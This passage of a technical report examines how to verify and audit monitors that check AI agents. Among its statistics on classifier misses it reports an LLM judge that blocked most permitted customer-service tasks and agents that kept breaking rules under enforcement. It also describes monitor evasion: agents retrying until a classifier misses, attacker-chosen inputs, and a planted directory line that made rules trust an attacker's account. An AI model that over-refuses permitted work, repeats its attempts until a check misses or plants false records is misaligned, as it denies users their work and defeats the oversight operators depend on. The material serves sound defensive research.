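*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that checking the same proposal again is different from drawing a new one. Requiring every proposal to pass two checks would lower the 83% to 20% if the checks' errors were independent, but would leave it at 83% if the checks always made the same mistakes.

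Several design rules follow:

- **Limit attempts per task.** If the agent can reset the count by rewording its request or opening a new session, the limit has no effect.
- **Escalate early.** On an ordinary task where 1% of proposals are bad, the gateway refuses about 1.9% of them, against 94% on the bad task. If one task in 1,000 is of the bad kind, two refusals in a row raise the probability that this is one from 0.1% to 70%. The figure is too high if false alarms repeat on similar text, but a person should still look at the task before a third attempt.
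- **Don't give a new label to every new wording.** Under the rule "never send a message that contains personal data", each draft gets a fresh label and a fresh chance of a miss. The office policy labels the file instead. Once the classifier has recognised personal data there, the policy stays open until the user confirms, however often the agent rewrites its email.

A formula can also make a refusal last. Let *denied* be true when the gateway has just refused an email. Then

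always(*send* implies not((not *confirm*) since *denied*))

forbids sending anything after a refusal until the user confirms. The formula has the same form as the office policy, and all its atoms come from the log.

### Inputs that someone has chosen

An agent that retries may find the classifier's mistakes by accident, while an attacker looks for them deliberately. An average error rate puts no limit on the error rate for inputs an attacker chooses. For example, a miss rate of 1% can mean that the classifier has a 1% chance of missing any given text, or that it always misses 1% of texts and never misses the others. The average on ordinary traffic is the same in both cases, but in the second case anyone who finds one of the missed texts can get it past the classifier every time.

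Ray states what would be needed for a limit. Suppose that calibration on ordinary cases keeps the chance of an unsafe run below δ, that a run has H steps, and that an attacker who can alter the text within certain bounds can raise the miss rate by at most η. Then

P(unsafe run) ≤ δ + H × η

With δ = 5%, 20 steps and η = 2 percentage points, the limit is 45%. In Ray's test, one fixed, short addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 classifiers. With margins that large, the limit reaches 100% within five steps and provides no guarantee.

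The formula requires the largest possible value of η, but attempts to break a classifier give only a lower bound. Without a proven upper bound, a claim based on measured error rates must exclude inputs chosen by an attacker. Protection against attackers then has to come from conditions that text can't influence, such as a fixed list of recipients.

### Auditing sessions that nobody flagged

Reviewers tend to start with the sessions that the monitor flagged, but those sessions can reveal only false alarms, not misses. In the experiment with Ornith and Gemma, the automatic check rejected 39 of Ornith's answers and 56 of Gemma's, and all 95 were wrong. It also accepted 69 answers from Ornith, of which 25 were wrong, and 62 from Gemma, of which 11 were wrong. The check therefore missed 39% of Ornith's wrong answers and 16% of Gemma's, yet it would have looked perfect to someone who reviewed only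 the rejections.

An operator should therefore also draw a random sample of unflagged sessions at regular intervals and have people read them in full. If the readers find no overlooked violation in 300 such sessions, the operator can conclude by the rule of three that at most about 1% of unflagged sessions contain one.

That limit holds for one audit. An operator who repeats the audit every week and publishes a new 95% limit each time will probably publish a wrong one during the year. By the union bound, all 52 limits are right together with 95% confidence if each has a probability of at most 0.05/52, or about 0.1%, of being wrong. This raises the "3" in the rule of three to about 6.9, so a clean audit needs about 690 sessions to support the same 1% limit.

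### Correcting the observed violation rate

The share of flagged sessions is not the share of sessions with a violation. Suppose that the monitor flags 3% of sessions, and that tests on whole sessions gave it a detection rate of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Detection is 1 minus the miss rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. If v is the true share of sessions with a violation, the flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

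0.03 = 0.90 × v + 0.02 × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives

v = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 1.1%

In 10,000 sessions, about 102 of the 300 flags are right, 198 are false alarms, and the monitor misses about 11 violations.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. It doubles to 2.2% if the specificity is 99% and drops to zero if it is 97%, whereas lowering the detection rate to 80% only moves the estimate to 1.3%. If the engineers had based the 98% specificity on ten false alarms in 500 clean sessions, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 1.0% to 3.7%, and the true violation rate could be anything from 0 to 2.3%. A report should give that range along with the 1.1%.

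The correction also assumes that the error rates have not changed, and the share of flagged sessions is a poor check on this. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 50%, that share would fall only from 3.0% to 2.5%, which looks like a small improvement in the agent's behaviour. The audit of unflagged sessions is a better check. If the old rates still hold, a random sample of 400 contains 0.5 overlooked violations on average, and three or more only about 1% of the time. An auditor who finds three should stop using the old miss rate.

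### Testing whether errors coincide

The audited sessions can also show whether misses cluster. Take sessions in which reviewers found at least two messages with personal data, and choose two of these messages at random from each. If m is the miss rate and m₂ the share of pairs in which the classifier missed both messages, the correlation is

ρ = (m₂ − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Han uses this formula for two verdicts on the same item and shows that two verdicts per item are enough to estimate the correlation. With 400 pairs and a miss rate of 5%, independent errors would produce about one double miss. If there are ten double misses, m₂ is 2.5% and ρ is 0.47, so calculations for this classifier should not assume independence.

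An engineer can use Kohli's method to check whether such a result is due to chance. A program randomly shuffles the misses among messages of similar difficulty thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show as much clustering as the real data. In Kohli's study of nine models, none of the 10,000 shuffles produced as much clustering as the real data.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a test for errors shared by two classifiers, which needs no human labels. Each classifier judges a statement and its opposite separately, for example "this file contains personal data" and "this file contains no personal data". If both classifiers accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. The fraction of such cases is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. The true rate can be far higher, because the test misses consistent errors, such as when both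 classifiers wrongly accept "no personal data" and reject the opposite. Depending on the model and method, between 5% and 78% of the shared errors showed up as contradictions.

### Where VEPA's guarantee ends

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) states exactly where its guarantee stops, which few published systems do. VEPA is a guard for agents that learns new rules from feedback. A language model, the parser, turns each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the data's sensitivity and the recipient's affiliation. Rules over these fields then allow or refuse the action, and a program checks that no two rules can give opposite answers for the same record.

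Nguyen and colleagues write that "our guarantees apply after parsing". They guarantee that the decision for a given record is always the same and never contradictory. They add that the parser can make mistakes and that hostile inputs can affect it. If no rule applies, a second call to a language model can decide, and the guarantee doesn't cover that decision either. LEANGUARD's theorem is similarly limited because it assumes faithful observations, but in LEANGUARD ordinary code makes those observations.

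A reader could still infer too much from the word "verified". VEPA's decisions were fully reproducible but often wrong. On actions that its rules covered, it scored 0.81 and 0.76 on two benchmarks. The score combines both kinds of error, and 1 is perfect.

A rule takes effect once its estimated error rate is below 5%, but the estimate is a median, so under the paper's model the probability that the true rate is above 5% can be as high as one half. Thirteen supporting cases without a contradiction are enough for a rule to take effect, though the method used for the classifier would give a 95% upper limit of about 21% on its error rate. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases helped to create the rule, which makes it look better than it is, and that the estimate isn't valid for all rounds of learning at once.

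### Wording the claim

Here is a weak claim for the office agent:

> A formally verified monitor guarantees that the agent never sends personal data outside the organisation without the user's confirmation.

The proof doesn't support "never", because it takes the classifier's labels as given. Adding the classifier's accuracy would not help, because readers can't work out the miss rate from accuracy alone.

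A sound claim separates what someone has proved from what someone has measured. With invented figures, it could read:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Proved | The monitor reports a violation exactly when the labelled run breaks the formula. If the labels for *send* and *confirm* are right and the classifier misses no personal data in a session, the gateway lets no forbidden email through. |
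| Measured | In 3,000 sessions, reviewers found no forbidden email that had got through. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of sessions contain one. The agent attempted a forbidden email in 40 sessions, and the gateway blocked all 40. It also blocked 36 of 1,200 allowed emails (3%). |
| On what data | A random sample of all sessions in October 2026, flagged or not, with enforcement switched on and refusals visible to the agent. Two people read each session in full and applied version 3 of the definition of personal data. The claim names the versions of the agent's model, the classifier, its prompt and its threshold. |
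| Assumed | The formula says what the policy means. Every email goes through the gateway, and the log is correct. The reviewers overlooked nothing. Later sessions resemble those of October. Nobody writes text in order to mislead the classifier. |
| Valid until | One of the named versions or the definition changes, or an audit finds more overlooked violations than these figures allow. |

The claim should include the 40 attempts because the 0.1% could mislead readers on its own. Most sessions involve no attempt to break the policy, so the rate per session can be low even if the gateway often fails to stop one. With no failures in 40 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the share of forbidden emails that get through is 7.2%.

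The blocked emails belong there too, because a gateway that blocks everything never lets a violation through. Ray calibrated 23 classifiers for a miss rate of at most 5%, but had only 35 violations to divide between calibration and testing. That was too few to support any threshold except one that blocks every action, so all 23 classifiers met the target that way.

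## Whether the verified temporal part adds assurance

An operator could give a language model the whole log and the policy in English and ask whether the agent broke the policy, instead of labelling every step and having a monitor check a formula against the labels. Such a judge is easier to set up, and engineers can measure its error rate on whole sessions. A separate monitor adds assurance only if it prevents mistakes that the judge would make.

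### Fact errors and ordering errors

A judge can make two kinds of error on the office agent's six-step run. It can make a fact error by missing the personal data in the file at step 5. It can also get every fact right but make an ordering error by treating the confirmation at step 4 as covering the email at step 6. A labeller combined with a correct monitor can still make fact errors, but not ordering errors.

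Suppose that fact errors lead to a wrong verdict in a share f of runs under either method, and that the judge independently makes an ordering error in a share o of runs. If an ordering error never happens to correct a fact error, then

share of wrong verdicts from the judge = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − o)

share of wrong verdicts from the labeller and monitor = f

The monitor therefore prevents wrong verdicts in a share (1 − f) × o of runs. With f = 5%:

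| Policy and judge | Ordering error | Judge wrong | Labeller and monitor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, any judge | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Policy about order, strong judge | 1% | 5.95% | 5% |
| Policy about order, weak judge | 20% | 24% | 5% |

A one-step policy, such as "never send a message that contains personal data", doesn't depend on the order of events, so the monitor can't improve the verdict. For policies that do depend on order, the monitor prevents about one wrong verdict in 100 runs with the strong judge and 19 with the weak judge.

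The calculation assumes that both methods make the same number of fact errors, which may bias the comparison against the judge. A labeller must decide every atom at every step, often from a small part of the log, while a judge can read the whole log and concentrate on the facts that matter. If splitting the work raises the share of runs spoiled by fact errors from 5% to 7%, the separate monitor is worse than the strong judge but still far better than the weak one.

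The proof adds less assurance than the monitor does. A correct monitor avoids ordering errors even if no one has proved it correct, so the proof only rules out errors caused by bugs in the monitor. In the STAC experiment, the verified monitor agreed on every attack chain with the two unverified monitors and with a script written by Kekatos and colleagues, so the proof changed no verdicts. The labels mattered much more. The share of chains flagged ranged from 61.7% to 73.1% across four ways of sorting tools into risk classes. However, the formula in that experiment was simple, and bugs are more likely in monitors for rules with time limits and data values.

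### Judges that received the correct facts

Alamdari and colleagues compared judges with their own monitor, TRAC_R, in three simulated environments. Several language models, acting as agents, produced the logs. These agents had access to the rules but sometimes broke them.

- **Trucks.** The agent delivers 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules, for example that package 2 should arrive before package 1.
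- **TextWorld.** The agent prepares a meal in a text game under four rules, for example that it must examine each item right after taking it.
- **ScienceWorld.** The agent uses a thermometer in a simulated laboratory under five rules, for example that it must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

The researchers tested four ways of finding the violations. The first judge received only the log and the rules in English. The second also received examples of each rule being kept or broken. The third also received a list of the atoms that were actually true at each step. The fourth method used a language model only to label the atoms and left the rest to TRAC_R.

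The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of reports that are correct) and recall R (the share of real cases that the method reports):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over 40 runs, TRAC_R with a language model as labeller had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small model as labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges.

The most informative result is that giving the judges correct labels did not reliably raise their F1. Errors about the facts could not explain the mistakes they made with those labels. This suggests that much of the judges' error came from applying the rules to a sequence of events, the step that a monitor takes over.

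In ScienceWorld, all six models labelled 98% or 99% of atoms correctly. In TextWorld, the smallest model, Qwen-7B, reached 87% and the others 98% or 99%. In Trucks, all six scored between 77% and 79%. A small model did about as well there as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the low scores may have come from unclear atoms or prompts rather than a lack of ability. TRAC_R still had the highest F1 in Trucks, which is possible because many wrong labels do not change a verdict.

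### Longer gaps, more rules and more facts

To study ordering errors alone, Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial logs with explicitly stated facts. A typical entry lists a red oval, the number 19 and a deer at step 5. Models had to determine whether a log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The simple rule required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex rule required a chain of events that could continue in two ways at each of four points, which gave 16 acceptable sequences. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways:

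| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models got worse from a distance of about 10 and fell almost to guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too, and small models fell to guessing |
| Rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Small models got clearly worse | Frontier models got worse too |
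| Objects described at each step | Small models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

The log grew along with the distance between the events, so the first row does not show whether length or distance caused the difficulty. In a separate test with seven kinds of rule, using precise instead of informal English, or adding the formula, did not improve the models' overall performance.

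The office policy is much closer to the simple rule than to the complex one. A frontier model that judges only this policy may therefore perform like the strong judge in the earlier calculation, leaving little for a monitor to improve. A company with 20 interacting rules and sessions of hundreds of steps is closer to the conditions in which even frontier models made mistakes.

### Limits of these experiments

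The atoms in all these experiments were facts about games or artificial events. Code could read the correct answer from the game's state, and nobody could reasonably dispute it. An atom like *pd* is harder to label, and fact errors then become the main source of wrong verdicts. If fact errors make 30% of verdicts wrong and the ordering error is 20%, the judge is wrong in 44% of runs and the labeller with a monitor is wrong in 30%. The monitor still helps, but few operators would accept either error rate.

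The reference answers in the three environments came from TRAC_R given perfect labels, so with those labels it would score perfectly by definition, while a judge could lose points for a correct answer. For example, ScienceWorld has a rule that the agent must not look around twice in a row. If the agent looks around three times in a row, TRAC_R reports a violation at the second look and resets, so it treats the third look as the first of a new series and reports nothing. A judge that flags the third look is right according to the English rule, but the flag counts as a false alarm. A judge can also lose points by finding a real violation but assigning it to the wrong step. Some of the judges' apparent ordering errors may therefore be differences in how they interpreted the rules or the task.

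The artificial logs avoid this problem because the models only had to judge a complete log against one plain rule, or several separate ones. But the models had to answer "VALID" or "INVALID" without tools. A judge that can run code could write a program to check the order, as a monitor does. The remaining difference would be that engineers review a monitor once, while the judge might write a different program for every log.

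Developers have also replaced the models in these audits, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with stronger ones. Frontier models already handled the simple rule well, so a monitor's advantage on simple policies has probably shrunk. The results are weaker evidence of how newer models would do on complex policies.

### Newer evidence on judges

Long logs also remain hard to judge for practical reasons. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests how well language models agree with people about the progress of agents that operate a computer. A task can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. For each step, the judge has to decide which subgoal the step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the agent makes progress on it. The researchers had to try many designs for the judge, and several models returned errors because the input was too large or contained too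 many images. The test combines facts and order, so it does not measure ordering errors separately.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares judges with temporal rules on live agents. Its system, ContrAgent, expresses each rule as a contract with two temporal-logic formulas: an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. Code reads all the atoms from tool calls, results and messages, without a language model.

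They tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted by the written procedure and others are forbidden. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted 40 tasks in each field. The last two columns cover only tasks with ten or more rules:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Permitted, 10+ rules | Forbidden, 10+ rules |
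|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 18% | 84% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 6% | 96% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The judge blocked almost everything it should have, but it also blocked most of what it should have allowed. With one or two rules, though, agents under the judge completed 68% of permitted tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge confused the order of events, lacked facts or was simply too cautious. ContrAgent also had an advantage, because the researchers built its contracts from the same written procedures that define which tasks are permitted. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software that ContrAgent came from.

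Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gave the same structured facts to a logic program, a hand-written program and an open language model, gpt-oss-120b. In one test, each had to decide whether to admit a tool, which did not involve the order of events. With only the tools' descriptions and records of their system calls, the model had an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.77 for the logic program. With richer evidence, both reached 0.86. In the other test, each had to allow or block particular uses of the tools, and all three were right in all 20 cases, including eight workflows with several steps. But the researchers designed the cases together with the rules, and eight workflows are too few to rule out a weak judge. A judge with an ordering error of 20% would get all eight right about 17% of the time, compared with about 92% for one with an ordering error of 1%.

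An operator can measure a particular judge's ordering error instead of relying on published results. The operator takes runs whose atoms people have already labelled, gives the judge the log and the labels, and runs the monitor on the same labels. Both then have the correct facts, so every disagreement is either an ordering error or a sign that the judge applies a different reading of the rule from the formula's. If 300 randomly chosen runs produce no disagreements, the judge's ordering error is at most about 1%, and a monitor would prevent few mistakes.

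### What single-step checks miss

A monitor also has a simpler competitor, which is a program that checks each tool call on its own. Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs that such a program cannot judge correctly, because every call in them is acceptable by itself:

- The agent issues a refund before checking the refund policy.
- It changes a file after a money-laundering check that should have made the file final.
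- It makes a third transfer under a limit of two.
- It reads untrusted content and then sends something without a new confirmation.

ContrAgent caught all four and raised no alarm on a compliant run. These results show that such violations are possible, but don't measure how common they are.

Many recorded attacks lack the earlier events that a temporal rule checks for. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval", but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains did. The rules therefore flagged nearly every risky action, and a list of risky tool names would have given almost the same verdicts. This is partly due to the design of the benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, an older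 set of customer-service tasks with more conversation, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

History helped more when the record contained it. In one pair of AgentDojo runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The three tools are the same, so a check needs to know where the account number came from. The researchers compared general rules with versions that use this kind of history:

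| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| No transfer to a payee absent from earlier account records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| No sending or sharing without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| No email to a recipient absent from earlier directory entries | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Using the history removed false alarms but missed a few attacks, and it did not catch any more. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. Across all the models in the AgentDojo records, the versions with history cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs and 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs that the general rules had flagged. These versions could not add any alarms, because they apply an extra condition to the same actions.

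Other records suggest the importance of order varies greatly between tasks. When Xiao and colleagues checked recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, 74% to 100% of the violations they caught for each model concerned a value or threshold. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7's most common violation was visible in a single turn. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, it wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Order mattered more for o4-mini, which in 46% of its successful telecoms runs acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

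*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on procedures with between 2 and 50 required tool calls and checked the runs against temporal rules. Each model did worst on the overall order of its calls, passing between 11% and 69% of these checks. A test of final answers would miss such failures. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order.

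These figures may exaggerate the harm, because Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules from one correct run for each task. An agent that followed a different order broke the rules even if the order didn't affect the result. The tools only did arithmetic, which made the labels exact but the tasks unlike most real work.

Enforcing the rules had mixed effects. In one setting, the gateway blocked a forbidden call the first time and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for two. In a stricter setting, the gateway ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models complied less than they did without enforcement. Correct verdicts about order therefore do not guarantee better behaviour, because the result also depends on how the agent responds.

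### The argument from measurement

Supporters of separate monitors can argue that separation is useful even if a judge makes few ordering errors, because reviewers can trace a mistake to its source. For each verdict, TRAC_R records the steps that changed the formula, with the agent's input and output, the labels and the remaining formula. If the monitor wrongly reports a violation at step 6, a reviewer can see that the verdict depends on the label *pd* at step 5 and check that file. After correcting the label, the reviewer can recompute the verdict exactly. A judge can also explain its verdict, but the explanation is not guaranteed to describe how the judge reached it.

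Separating the two parts also lets engineers test one at a time. In 5,435 recorded runs that contained a violation, Xiao and colleagues replaced the most influential label with the correct value. The share of violations that ContrAgent caught rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%, so labelling that atom better would have helped little. The researchers attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts did not cover. Engineers cannot run this test on a single judge, because they cannot correct one of its intermediate results separately.

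The remaining formula can also help prevent violations. Alamdari and colleagues built a version of TRAC_R that samples an agent's possible next steps, estimates the chance of a violation within three steps, and intervenes if that chance is too high. To intervene, it can add the remaining formula to the agent's prompt in plain English, choose the best of five sampled actions, or hand the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

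However, an operator needs the error rate of the whole system, and people can measure that for a judge by reading complete sessions. Measuring each atom does not replace this work, because the same classifier can let through very different shares of forbidden emails depending on how often users confirm, as happened in the four-state model of the office policy. Separate labels also create more to measure, since with 20 atoms and 200 steps a labeller makes 4,000 decisions per run, while a judge gives one verdict.

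The argument from measurement is therefore strongest for operators who change their policies often. If a new policy uses atoms that engineers have already tested on the same traffic, they can apply the new formula to old labelled runs and get the correct verdicts at once. To test a judge on the new policy, they would first have to work out the correct verdict for every run.

### The argument from false confidence

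Critics can reply that a deterministic verdict can still be wrong, and that the word "verified" obscures this. A monitor given the same wrong label will produce the same wrong verdict every time. Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

One temporal check in AgentLTL shows how a precise rule can measure the wrong thing. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where certain functions were defined in 16 software projects. To detect answers given from memory, they required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool result. A refusal contains no such items, so it passes automatically. When the researchers told models to rely only on evidence, more answers passed, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals, not correct answers. The check and a language model judge that read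 the same runs agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but Cohen's kappa was 0.09, which means their agreement was barely better than chance.

Attackers can exploit labels that don't match reality. In the banking example, "this payee is known" is a permission atom, so the unsafe error is labeling it true when it is false. Kekatos and colleagues added a line resembling a directory entry for the attacker's account to each flagged run. The rule then treated the attacker as known in 94% of 403 flagged banking runs, and the corresponding rule for email did so in 99% of 203 runs. A verified monitor would still have correctly applied the policy to this false history.

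The researchers closed the gap by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The two versions gave the same results on runs without planted lines, so only a test with an attacker could reveal the difference. An attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool could still defeat the safer version.

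These failures concern what operators may claim, and none of them shows that a judge would do better. A planted line can also mislead a judge, and a judge can make ordering errors too. When engineers find a fault in a deterministic labeller, they can fix it, rerun every old case and know that the same input will not cause the same error again. Changing a judge's prompt, by contrast, may fix one case and break another.

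The objection is more convincing as advice about where to spend effort. If fact errors make 5% of verdicts wrong, halving those errors prevents 25 wrong verdicts in 1,000 runs. Proving the correctness of a monitor that already agrees with three other programs may prevent none. An operator who can easily use an existing verified monitor has good reason to do so, but one who would need a new proof should usually improve the labels first.

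### Adding up contracts between layers

Another argument for separate parts is that engineers can combine the parts' guarantees to limit the whole system's chance of failure. Bensalem and colleagues give each of the three layers in their architecture a probabilistic contract, under which the layer meets its guarantee with at least a stated probability if its assumptions hold. Since every layer has to work, the union bound implies that the system's chance of failure is at most the sum of the layers' chances.

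The same calculation works for the office agent. The figures here are invented:

| Part | Contract | Chance of failure per session, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | It misses no personal data | 4% |
| Tool log | It records every email and confirmation correctly | 0.1% |
| Monitor | It computes the right verdict from the labels | 0%, by proof |
| Gateway | It stops every email that the monitor rejects | 0.1% |
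| Whole system | No forbidden email gets through | 4.2% |

The proof replaces one estimate in this sum with zero. If the classifier changes, engineers only have to remeasure its term, provided the change does not affect how the agent behaves. ContrAgent's contracts contain no probabilities but have a related advantage. When a contract fails, the report shows whether the environment broke the assumption or the agent broke the guarantee.

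Adding up failure rates doesn't require a temporal monitor, because a judge can also have a contract, with its measured miss rate as a single term. An audit of whole sessions may also give a much lower upper bound on the failure rate than the sum, which counts harmless misses as failures. The sum is most useful before deployment or just after a change, when engineers have tested the parts but have few complete sessions.

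The total is also only as reliable as its terms. If the engineers estimated each of the three non-zero figures with 95% confidence, they can be at least 85% confident that all three are right, but not necessarily 95%.

The contracts are also less separate than the table suggests. The classifier's 4% figure holds only for text like the text it was tested on, so it may no longer apply once the gateway's refusals change the agent's behaviour or an attacker chooses the text. The total may then be anything up to 100%, even though the proof about the monitor is still valid.
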